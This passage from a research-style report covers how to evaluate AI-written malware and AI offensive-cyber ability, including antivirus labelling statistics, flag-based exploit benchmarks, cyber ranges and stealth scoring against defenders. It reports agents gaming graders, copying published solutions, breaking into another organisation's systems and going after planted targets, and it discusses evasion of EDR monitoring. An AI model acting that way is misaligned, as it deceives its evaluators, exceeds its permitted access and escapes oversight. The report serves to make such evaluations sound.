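Small changes in the training reports could also produce a much poorer forest. In one case, *Maat* chose trees with only one split because they scored better in validation than deeper trees, by the equivalent of a tenth of an app in a group of 4,871. About 85% of the training apps had at least one verdict change in the two weeks before that choice.

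The training apps were easy cases, chosen partly for their clear scan results. The 2019 test set had only ten malicious apps, so misclassifying one more lowers the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points. *Maat* may save researchers from searching repeatedly for a threshold, but they still need apps with trustworthy labels and have to check that the random forest works on new apps.

### Estimating accuracy without the answers

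Medical researchers face a similar problem when no perfect test exists for a disease. They use latent-class models, which treat each patient's true condition as an unobserved variable (*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, 2024). The models use the combinations of test results to estimate how accurate each test is and how common the disease is.

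For example, three engines' verdicts on a file can form eight combinations, such as "flagged, flagged, not flagged". The shares of files with each combination must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven separate numbers. The model also has seven unknowns: the share of malicious files, three sensitivities and three specificities. It can usually solve for all seven if the engines' errors are independent, because any agreement beyond chance then comes from whether the files are actually malicious.

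Shared errors break this reasoning. Suppose half of 1,000 files are malicious. Three products run the same engine and always give the same verdict, while a fourth engine is independent and more accurate. A latent-class model that assumes independence would produce these estimates:

| | True sensitivity | True specificity | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three products with one engine | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
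| Independent engine | 90% | 90% | 79% | 65% |

Because three products always give the same verdict, the model can fit the data only by treating that verdict as correct. It therefore rates the worst engine as perfect and attributes every disagreement to errors by the best one. It also estimates that 35% of the files are malicious, when the true share is 50%. These estimates reproduce the observed combinations of verdicts exactly, so a test of how well the model fits the data would not reveal the errors.

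### Nine million files and no answers

Du and colleagues applied a related method to 9.4 million files that VirusTotal had scanned in 2015. They first labelled each file by majority vote, then compared each engine with the majority and corrected for the errors they expected in the vote. Their method also assumes that engines err independently and that each engine has a single error rate for malicious files and a single error rate for harmless ones. They acknowledge that the second assumption may fail, because some engines are better at detecting certain types of malware.

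To make the engines more independent, they dropped one of Trend Micro's two engines and one of McAfee's. Kaspersky's estimated false-positive rate was 18.7% when they used the remaining 47 engines, and 5.8% when they used only Kaspersky, McAfee, Microsoft and Symantec. They treat the estimate from 47 engines as the true rate and conclude that researchers should use as many engines as possible.

The higher figure could also come from malware that most engines miss. With 47 engines, the correction changed almost nothing, so 18.7% is essentially the share that Kaspersky flagged among files most engines did not flag. If only 15 engines, including Kaspersky, flag a malicious file, the majority vote labels it benign, and Kaspersky's correct detection counts as a false positive. Malware with that few detections is common. By contrast, the ordinary harmless programs that Zhu's group made drew almost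 no false positives from any engine.

The researchers also estimated that a majority vote of the 47 engines was right about essentially every file. That result follows largely from their assumption that the engines err independently, because the majority of 47 independent votes will nearly always be right if most engines are right more often than not. Their simulations could not expose the problem with this assumption, because the researchers generated the simulated verdicts independently too.

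### Can a model allow for dependence?

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023), a simulation study in medical statistics, found that assuming tests err independently when they actually share errors biases the estimates and makes their stated uncertainty unreliable. Models that made this mistake still did much better than treating one imperfect test as infallible. A latent-class model may therefore be better than treating a detection count as ground truth, even if the model's own estimates are wrong.

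Adding terms for dependence between tests can help, but it also adds unknowns, and there may then be too little information for a unique answer. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain this problem in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* and developed an algorithm that limits the number of unknowns. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption* points out that the analyst needs to know which tests are dependent, ideally from understanding how they work.

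Seventy engines form 2,415 pairs, and vendors disclose only some of the links between engines. Even unlinked engines can make correlated errors, because some malware is harder for all of them to detect. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested models for cases where the pattern of dependence is unknown. Their models start by assuming that most dependence terms are small. That may be reasonable for a few medical tests, but it would need checking against known files before being used for antivirus engines.

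### Correcting an observed rate

Some evaluations need only the share of a model's programs that are malicious, not a label for each program. An evaluator who knows the sensitivity and specificity of the labelling method can estimate this from the share that it flags. The flagged files are a mixture of detected malware and false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

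Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and Du's group uses it to correct the majority vote. Suppose a method flags 40% of an AI model's programs and has a specificity of 95%. If its sensitivity is 80%, the true rate is 0.35 ÷ 0.75, or 47%. If its sensitivity is 60%, the true rate is 0.35 ÷ 0.55, or 64%. Lowering specificity to 90% while keeping sensitivity at 80% changes the result from 47% to 43%.

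The correction also magnifies random error. With 100 programs, an observed rate of 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.75 or 0.55 raises that to about 6.5 or 9 points, even if the sensitivity and specificity are known exactly.

Correcting verdicts with borrowed error rates can produce impossible estimates. For *MalTool*'s 1,300 undetected programs, assuming a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would lead to an estimate that −7% are malicious. All of them had passed tests designed to confirm harmful effects, so if we count them all as malicious, the engines' sensitivity on these programs was zero.

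The formula is circular for studies of evasion. The evasion rate is the share of a model's working malware that the engines miss, which is one minus their sensitivity. The formula requires the sensitivity as an input, so an evaluator would have to know the evasion rate before using the formula.

### When the engines treat two models differently

A harder problem arises when the engines are better at detecting one AI model's malware than another's. Suppose 60% of the programs from each of two models are truly malicious, and specificity is 95% for both:

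| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly malicious | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Flagged | 50% | 32% |
| Corrected rate, if sensitivity were 80% for both | 60% | 36% |

The correction works for A but makes B look far less capable of producing malware. Scanning more programs would not reveal the mistake, because a model with 36% malicious programs, scanned with a sensitivity of 80%, would also have 32% of its programs flagged.

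Differences of this size are realistic. By the last day of scanning Zhu's obfuscated ransomware, about 75% of the engines detected nearly every file from one obfuscation tool, but only about 25% did so for the other. Results could differ as much between two AI models that write or package code differently.

No correction solves this without a verified sample from each model. Suppose the evaluator takes 50 flagged and 50 unflagged programs at random from each model and establishes what they really are:

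| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious among 50 flagged | 48 | 47 |
| Malicious among 50 unflagged | 12 | 22 |
| Estimated true rate | 0.50 × 0.96 + 0.50 × 0.24 = 60% | 0.32 × 0.94 + 0.68 × 0.44 = 60% |

This calculation doesn't require assuming a sensitivity or specificity, and it also gives the evasion rates. Unflagged malware makes up 12% of A's programs and 30% of B's, so the engines miss a fifth of A's malware and half of B's.

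If the evaluator ignored the scans and checked 100 random programs from each model, the standard error would be about 4.9 percentage points for both. If the evaluator has scanned many programs, using the scans as above reduces the error to 3.3 points for A but leaves it at 4.9 for B. The engines are so poor at separating B's malicious programs from its harmless ones that the scans add almost no information to the verified sample.

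### A minimum reporting standard

Readers can judge a scan-based result only if they can see how much of it comes from the engines, the date and the type of file. A study that scores AI-written code should report at least the following:

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Dates of the first upload and every scan | Verdicts change, and vendors can learn from uploaded files |
| Every engine's name, version and result, including failures | The same count can come from different engines |
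| Scans on three consecutive days | They expose verdicts that change for one day and change back |
| Results at all thresholds | The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking |
| Counts with each group of related engines counted once | One decision can otherwise look like several |
| Results for obfuscated harmless programs | They show how often engines react to the disguise alone |
| Results for known malware | They show whether the engines can detect malware in this type of file |
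| A verified random subset from each AI model | It shows how often the engines are wrong about that model's programs |

The list of engines can change during a project. In the reports from 2006 to 2016 that Joyce's group studied, VirusTotal added or removed about one engine a month on average. Three days of scans are also only a partial remedy, because a vendor may have written a signature by the third day. Publishing each day's verdicts lets readers distinguish a lasting new detection from a brief one.

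The harmless and malicious controls should resemble the AI-written programs in language, packaging and obfuscation. If the model produces packaged Python programs, a control set of ordinary Windows software will give the wrong specificity. The malicious controls should include both unaltered samples of known malware and new variants that still do harm, such as the ransomware variants that Zhu's group made and ran by hand. The unaltered samples show whether the engines work on that type of file. The new variants give a fairer comparison with the AI-written programs, because no vendor has seen them before.

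Publishing every engine's results may conflict with Google Cloud's restriction on naming vendors. An evaluator without permission could list the engines and versions separately, then publish the verdicts under coded names. Readers could still recalculate the counts and look for engines that always agree.

### Where repaired verdicts are good enough

Repaired verdicts are most useful for sorting collections too large for people to check. ClarAVy has labelled about 40 million malicious files, which the antivirus results divided among 52,371 families. It estimates how often each product confuses one family with another, and it was 8 and 12 percentage points more accurate than the previous leading tool on two reference datasets. A researcher who wants thousands of examples of one family, or an analyst deciding which files to examine first, can tolerate some wrong labels.

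Screening works best when the researcher relies on only one of the two labels. *Android Malware Detection with Weak Ground Truth Data* (2017) builds on the observation that a malware label is much more precise than a benign one. On a million files, half of them malicious, the weighted method of Kantchelian and colleagues would flag 400,000 malicious files and only 500 harmless ones if it performed as they reported. The flagged files would make a good malware collection, but about 17% of the unflagged files would be malicious, so the researcher could not treat them as clean.

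Evaluations of evasion count undetected programs as successes, so they rely on the weaker label. They often compare only a few hundred programs from a handful of AI models, so people can verify a useful share of the programs.

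## How can an evaluation check that AI-written attack code works?

The most direct test of attack code is to run it and see whether it has the intended effect. In a functional check, the evaluator sets up an isolated target, defines a successful outcome in advance, runs the model's program and uses software to check for that outcome. *MalTool* used such checks to keep only programs that achieved a specified harmful effect. Because evaluators know the task, they can also supply the libraries, servers and input files that a general-purpose sandbox would lack.

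### Reading a planted secret

Suppose an evaluator is testing whether a model can write a program that reads a file it has no permission to read. Before each attempt, the grading software restores the target machine to a clean state and saves a random string of 32 hexadecimal characters in a file. It then checks that the administrator can read the file and an ordinary user cannot. The model's program runs as an ordinary user for a fixed time and submits a string, which the grading software compares with the one in the file.

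| What the program submits | Result | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it crashed | Fail | This attempt did not work |
| A made-up string | Fail | The program only appeared to work |
| The secret from an earlier attempt | Fail | The program reused an old answer |
| The current secret | Pass | The program obtained the secret by some route |

The secret string has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a lucky guess is practically impossible. How the code looks does not affect the score. The evaluator can test other effects the same way. To test data theft, for example, they can plant the secret in a document and check whether it arrives at a server they control.

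Evaluators call the planted string a flag. The name comes from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into prepared systems to find such strings. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used capture-the-flag tasks to compare models released since November 2022.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) applied the method to 898 tasks based on real software flaws. The flaws were in ordinary programs, the core of the Linux operating system, and V8, which runs JavaScript in Chromium-based browsers. For each task, an AI agent received a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. The agent had to turn these into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to run code without authorisation, and use it to reach a flag. With a limit of two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. The other five models each succeeded on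 54 or fewer.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. The time limit can also affect results. Given six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving tasks well after the second hour, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

### Where ground truth can come from

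A functional check is one of several ways to establish what a program really does:

| Source | Cost | Main errors | Practical scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an answer known by construction | People have to build each target | The target may be unrealistic or have another way in | Hundreds of tasks |
| Functional checks | Setting up the target and running the model | They can count shortcuts and miss effects nobody specified | Thousands of attempts |
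| Expert reverse engineering | Hours or days per program | Experts can disagree or overlook something | Dozens of programs in one study |
| Model-based judges | Minutes per program | They can miss decisive evidence or raise false alarms | Thousands of programs |

Evaluators can combine these sources. *ExploitGym*, for example, uses a flag known by construction and checks automatically whether the agent obtained it. The check costs almost nothing, but running GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, or about $31,000 for the whole benchmark.

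Expert analysis is often the best source of labels for malware that nobody on the research team wrote. In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues took the family names of 8,172 Android malware samples from 276 reports by security companies and independent analysts. They compared these names with the output of ClarAVy and a similar tool, AVClass2. Both tools named a family for 7,243 samples. For 25% of those, the tools agreed with each other but not with the experts.

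These errors carry over to classifiers trained on the labels. Two malware classifiers named about 97% of samples correctly after training on the expert labels, but only about 60% after training on the better tool's labels. The classifiers trained on antivirus labels were much better at grouping related samples than at naming them, so some of the gap comes from different naming conventions.

In *AndroTruth*, each tool found at least one malicious detection for all but 37 of the 8,172 samples, so the paper does not show that antivirus engines are equally poor at separating malware from harmless programs. But security companies had already investigated and written about this malware, so the result may not hold for code that a model has just produced.

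Expert reports also contain errors and take time. In their reports, Kaspersky assigned one sample to the Youzicheng family and IBM assigned it to Cookiethief. Bai and colleagues could not tell which was right and dropped the sample. Only 11% of the samples appeared in a public report within 30 days of reaching VirusTotal, and 28% took more than a year. An evaluator testing a new model would have to hire analysts instead of waiting for reports.

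### Can a language model replace the expert?

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, tested seven language models on 230 malicious and 25 harmless Android apps. Each model summarised an app's functions, then reported evidence of malicious behaviour, a verdict and a malware category. The researchers compared the answers for the malware with 62 expert reports. Four of the models gave these results:

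| Model | Malware recognised | Harmless apps cleared | Evidence (F1) | Category (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90% | 88% | 30% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 48% | 24% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 60% | 27% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 36% | 19% | 8% |

Claude was by far the best at recognizing harmless apps, but its overall accuracy of about 89% was slightly below the 90% a judge would score by calling every app malicious. Evaluators therefore need to include many harmless programs when they test a judge.

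The models often recognised suspicious functions without working out how they fitted together. In a manual review of 350 of their reports, 34% of the failures came from missing the decisive evidence and 24% from failing to connect pieces of an attack. Giving the models an app's name, signing details and other metadata helped most of them recognise harmless apps, but did not consistently improve the evidence they gave. A judge may therefore do worse on a newly generated program that has no such metadata. The tested models are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

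Model judges did far better in *ExploitGym*, where the question was easier. An automatic check had already confirmed that the agent obtained the flag, and the judge only had to decide from the full record whether the agent had used the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 agreed with human experts on all 58 test cases and Claude Opus 4.6 on 56. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted two of the 28 cases in which the agent had used a different flaw. Since it was the only judge for Mythos Preview, that model's 157 successes may be a slight overcount. The Rogan–Gladen correction would reduce them to about 152, although 28 cases are too few for a precise correction.

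### FrontierCyber: real systems without a known solution

Unlike *ExploitGym*, which tells the agent which flaw to use, *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark released in June 2026 by the security-testing company Irregular, requires the agent to find one. Its targets are real phones, databases, browsers and other software, with no planted flaws. Each challenge specifies an environment, an objective and a configuration, which sets the agent's tools, information and time or token budget. For example, the agent might start with an unprivileged app on a physical phone and have to obtain a file from the Downloads folder.

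A hidden flag or similar marker confirms full success. Irregular also plants markers that reveal partial progress. For example, a phone's browser should not be able to find out which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a leak, even if it never reaches the objective. Experts review partial solutions that a machine cannot score.

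Nobody knows in advance how hard such a challenge is. Irregular predicts its difficulty from features such as the target's defences and how closely security researchers have already examined it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the success rates of two OpenAI models on the same set of 226 challenges:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
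| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The overall improvement is large, but the difficulty predictions worked poorly below the Elite level. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular plans to recalibrate difficulty after the runs. Until then, solving a "Hard" challenge is not necessarily more impressive than solving a "Medium" one.

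Scores from different dates are not comparable either. In an earlier evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the same model solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%), compared with 15% in the later one. The set of challenges had changed, and a challenge can become easier when someone publishes the flaw or a fix.

In one task that GPT-5.6 Sol solved, it had to run code outside a restricted environment. The model noticed a fix that developers had added to the public source code 55 minutes before the test began, worked out that the installed version still had the flaw, and obtained the flag about four hours into the test. This is a real and dangerous skill, but it differs from discovering a flaw without help, and the flag alone would not have shown which of the two the model had done.

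Irregular worked with OpenAI on both evaluations and published only success rates and a few case studies without technical details. Withholding the details protects people who still use the vulnerable systems, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

### Passing for the wrong reason

Agents can pass a functional check without doing the intended task. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found agents looking up published solutions to capture-the-flag challenges and crashing servers instead of exploiting the intended flaws. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, in which the agent obtains the answer, from grader gaming, in which the agent exploits a scoring mistake.

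Checking only the final answer will miss much of the gaming by AI agents. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 runs by AI agents and found some form of gaming in 314 of them. The agents typically did legitimate work first and took the shortcut later. In some tasks, the grader opened the agent's file in a way that let code inside it run during scoring.

An evaluation can close some of these gaps by running the grader on a separate machine, treating everything the agent submits as untrusted and generating a new secret for every attempt. ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates on CVE-Bench, another benchmark of attacks on real flaws, fell after its developers fixed two weaknesses in its tasks and scoring.

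Evaluators can also review the record of what the agent did. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes language-model reviewers that score each record against a list of known forms of cheating and a general category for new ones. People still need to check a sample of the scores.

Planting targets that an honest agent would leave alone gives stronger evidence of cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds files that an honest agent has no reason to open and logs every access to them. Each logged access is real, but agents may also cheat without opening these files, so the result is a minimum estimate of cheating. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar test that OpenAI developed after agents running *ExploitGym* broke into another organisation's systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the planted targets in 56% of tests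 and GPT-6 Astra in none.

A strict check can also exclude real ability. *ExploitGym* counts a success only if the agent uses the intended flaw, but agents often reached the flag through another one:

| Model | Flags obtained | Through the intended flaw | Through another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |

Mythos Preview leads by 31% if only the intended flaw counts, but by 8% if every flag counts. The stricter score suits a company that wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is. An evaluator measuring general offensive ability would also count a different way in as a success, provided the agent did not attack the grader or copy an answer. Publishing both scores lets readers use the one that fits their purpose.

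### Does success on a prepared target transfer?

Evaluators often simplify a target so that the test runs reliably, and this can make it easier to attack. *ExploitGym*'s main results come from targets with several standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues turned the defences on and reran the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. Some of the drop may be due to chance, since an agent can fail on a second attempt even when nothing has changed. Rerunning the same tasks with the defences still off would show how much.

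FrontierCyber keeps more of the target's normal defences, but not always all of them. GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in a common browser and used it to run code, but Irregular had disabled one of the browser's main protections. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past that protection.

A prepared target can also make a model look weaker than it is. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, but in expert-led assessments OpenAI found that the model could break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer. The two evaluations presumably differed in their targets, time limits and human involvement, so the model's score of zero on Elite challenges is not an upper limit on what it can do.

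Even the most realistic of these tests leave out much of an actual attack. In the Axios article *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, said evaluators are "very far away" from measuring whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment. Slater has an interest in making this claim because Armadin sells testing services, but the fall in *ExploitGym* scores supports his concern. The prepared targets described here also had no security team trying to detect and stop the attack.

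### When every model passes

A benchmark stops distinguishing between models once most of them solve most of its tasks. On Cybench, a widely used set of capture-the-flag challenges, the best scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. Irregular's 22 short tasks have a similar problem. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all of them at least once, while GPT-6 Astra solved 20, even though Astra solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol.

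Evaluators can use new tasks to check whether a model's score depends on answers it saw in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but with only 20 flaws in the set, each one changes the score by five percentage points.

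Tasks stay useful for longer when they are kept private, as Irregular's short tasks are. Making tasks longer also helps for a while. In late 2025, Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reported that no tested model had solved any of its new multi-step attack scenarios. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10 scenarios in a similar suite at least once.

### What did the model add?

A high score does not show what a new model contributes, because existing tools, older models or people might have solved the same tasks. The evaluator can find out by giving each of them the same targets and time. Suppose a new model solves 24 of 40 tasks, with these invented results for the controls:

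| Control | Tasks solved | Also solved by the new model | Solved only by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tools, run by a fixed script | 10 | 9 | 15 |
| Older model | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Skilled person with existing tools | 20 | 14 | 10 |

The new model solved 15 tasks that the tools alone did not, and 11 that the older model did not. The two models' totals differ by only 9 because the older model solved two tasks that the new one missed. Similarly, in *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.5 had 37 fewer successes than Mythos Preview but solved 29 tasks that Mythos Preview did not. Each model had one attempt per task, so some of those differences may be luck.

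A comparison with existing tools can reduce a model's apparent contribution more than any other control. In the studies of rewritten malware, Malguise lowered detection rates almost as much as *LLMalMorph* did, even though Malguise doesn't use a language model. An evaluation of exploits should likewise include a run with publicly available attack tools and no model.

Comparing a model with an older one shows whether an ability is new. GPT-5.6 Sol found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, but Irregular's comparison showed that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe ones. For a fair comparison, both models need the same instructions, tools and number of attempts. In *ExploitGym*, Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, which may have helped it.

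Having people do the same task for comparison is expensive, so evaluators often estimate how they would perform. Irregular estimated that an experienced practitioner would need several days to exploit one of the database flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited, but nobody timed a person doing it. To measure how much a model helps attackers, evaluators should also randomly assign people to work with or without it.

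How a model compares with people can depend on the time limit. Anthropic entered Claude in a 2025 competition against about 180 teams from technology companies. After an hour, Claude had solved 13 of 30 challenges and was in fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th.

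## How can an evaluation measure whether defenders would notice?

Defenders can stop a working attack if they notice it in time. Functional checks confirm that a program has its intended effect, but usually on targets that nobody is watching. To find out whether defenders would notice, an evaluator has to add a defence and record how it reacts.

Here, an AI system is stealthy if it completes a stated task without a timely alert from a stated defence. The definition includes the task because an agent that does nothing will never cause an alert, and the defence because the same activity may trigger an alert in one product but not another. An alert is timely if it comes before a deadline the evaluator set in advance, such as the moment the agent completes the task.

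Defenders can notice an attack at several points. An antivirus engine may flag a file before it runs, which is the only one of these points that a detection count measures. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software may raise an alert about what a program does. Someone in the security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's alerts, may then read the alert and disconnect the machine.

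In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the results of simulated attacks on two organisations that had volunteered for them, a government organisation and a water utility. The attackers used nearly identical methods on both, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that EDR software at the government organisation raised low- and medium-severity alerts, but the staff did not respond. Thousands of false positives, some rated more severe, had buried the real alerts. Staff at the water utility quarantined the three affected workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

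The attack on the government organisation was not stealthy by the definition above, because the software detected it. It succeeded because nobody acted. The water utility's staff were slower to respond at some stages than at others. When CISA's team started again from a machine the utility had given it access to, it reached sensitive business systems and cloud services before the staff isolated a system near the industrial controls.

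### Scoring stealth and success together

For each run, an evaluator should record whether the agent completed the task, which alerts it caused, when the first alert came and whether the agent finished before defenders could respond. Let *S* be the time at which the agent completes the task, *A* the time of the first alert, and *R* the time defenders need to contain the attack after that alert. Then:

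stealthy success: *S* < *A*

success before response: *S* < *A* + *R*

If no alert comes, *A* is infinite. If the agent never completes the task, *S* is infinite and the run counts as neither kind of success. Here are four invented runs, scored with two of the water utility's response times:

| Run | Task complete | First alert | Stealthy success | Success if response takes 2 minutes | Success if response takes 20 minutes |
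|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 min | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 50 min | 45 min | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | 50 min | 10 min | No | No | No |
| 4 | Never | None | No | No | No |

In run 2 the agent beats the slower defenders by being fast rather than stealthy. In run 4 it triggers no alert because it makes no progress, but an evaluator who reported only alerts would rate run 4 as highly as run 1.

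The average time to the first alert can mislead too. Here it is 27.5 minutes, but that average covers only runs 2 and 3 and omits the one stealthy success. A better measure is the share of runs with an alert within 10 minutes, within an hour and so on, reported with the number of runs still going at each point.

The last two columns are estimates because they assume that the response would stop the whole attack. Defenders might instead disconnect one machine while the agent carries on from another, or the agent might notice the defenders and change its plan. Only a test with live defenders can show whether either would happen.

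False alarms also make defenders less likely to notice an attack. If a system raises 1,000 false alerts a day and analysts have time to read 100, chosen at random, a single real alert has about a 10% chance of being read that day. With five real alerts, the chance that an analyst reads at least one is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). In practice, analysts start with the most severe alerts, so a low-severity one may have a much smaller chance. A simulated network without ordinary users will produce few false alarms, so its defenders may notice attacks they would miss at work. Evaluators should therefore simulate normal activity too and report how many alerts it causes.

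### Irregular's evasion challenges

Some evaluations already include a defence. Irregular, which also runs FrontierCyber, has a set of evasion challenges in which an AI system must perform a task without being detected by monitoring such as EDR software. The system receives a goal, a description of the environment and a limited number of interactions. As in Irregular's other challenges, it passes if it obtains a hidden flag.

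Irregular's description does not specify whether an alert ends the run, or how soon it has to come. A failure could therefore mean that the defence caught the model or that the model could not do the task. Publishing the two kinds of failure separately would make the scores much more useful without revealing any techniques.

Irregular included evasion in its tests of GPT-5, which OpenAI cited in that model's 2025 system card, the document a laboratory publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Irregular found that GPT-5 planned better than earlier models but was unreliable, and sometimes identified the right approach without pursuing it. Its summary gives no separate score for evasion. For two of OpenAI's 2026 models, Irregular published average success rates in each area:

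| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

So GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger attacker by most measures, was no better at evasion on average. It solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. The two it never solved must have been evasion challenges, because it always succeeded in the other two areas.

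Those 22 challenges are split among all three areas, so one or two of them can change an area's average a lot. The flat score is still a reason not to treat general hacking ability as a proxy for stealth.

### The AI Security Institute's ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which people or AI agents can attempt attacks. AISI built one called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

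AISI tested Mythos Preview on a range with no active defenders or defensive tools, and did not penalize the model for actions that would trigger security alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) had already criticised capture-the-flag tests for representing defensive monitoring poorly and described plans for ranges with defensive tools. After the April result, AISI said it would work on ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

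AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has some of these. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login, and must recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research network's main administrator account. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the totals as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra; GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

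| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately planted way in | Yes | No |
| Automated endpoint protection | No | Yes |
| People or AI agents responding to alerts | No | No |
| First complete success | April 2026 | Reported in December 2026 |

The models faced automated protection and got past it in 23 runs. But *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions that helped them. AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects login credentials, because they did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

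The result is limited as evidence of stealth because nobody in the range would have acted on an alert. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team as quick as the water utility's would have had hours to act on an early alert. The success rate does not show whether any run triggered one.

AISI gave the models only the objective, so they had no stated reason to avoid attention. An agent told to stay unnoticed might cause fewer alerts, but it might also take longer or fail more often. AISI could measure the instruction's effect by running the same model with and without it and comparing when the first alerts occur.

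### Ranges with live defenders

Two studies from 2026 added AI defenders to cyber ranges. In one, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), an AI attacker faced several networks both with and without an AI defender. Depending on the network, it captured between 41% and 100% of its target flags or machines without a defender, and between 0% and 55% with one. On one military-style network, it took all 16 machines without a defender and none with one.

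These figures reflect more than detection, because the defenders both watched for intruders and strengthened the machines' security settings. A changed password, for example, can stop an attacker whom nobody has noticed. To separate the effects, an evaluator could test each network with no defender, with stronger settings only, with monitoring and response only, and with both.

Faster detection did not always help. On an enterprise network, a small model called alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did when defending the same network. But alias2-mini failed to change passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker took 45% fewer machines and needed about three times as long. Time to the first alert is therefore a poor measure of a defence unless the evaluator also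 reports what happened next. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, although this result is unfavourable to that model.

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) made stealth an explicit part of the score. It recorded how many machines the attacker took over, how long the defender took to detect it and which behaviour revealed it. Each session lasted about six hours, including 30 minutes for the defender to prepare before the attack. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five known hacking groups. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini.

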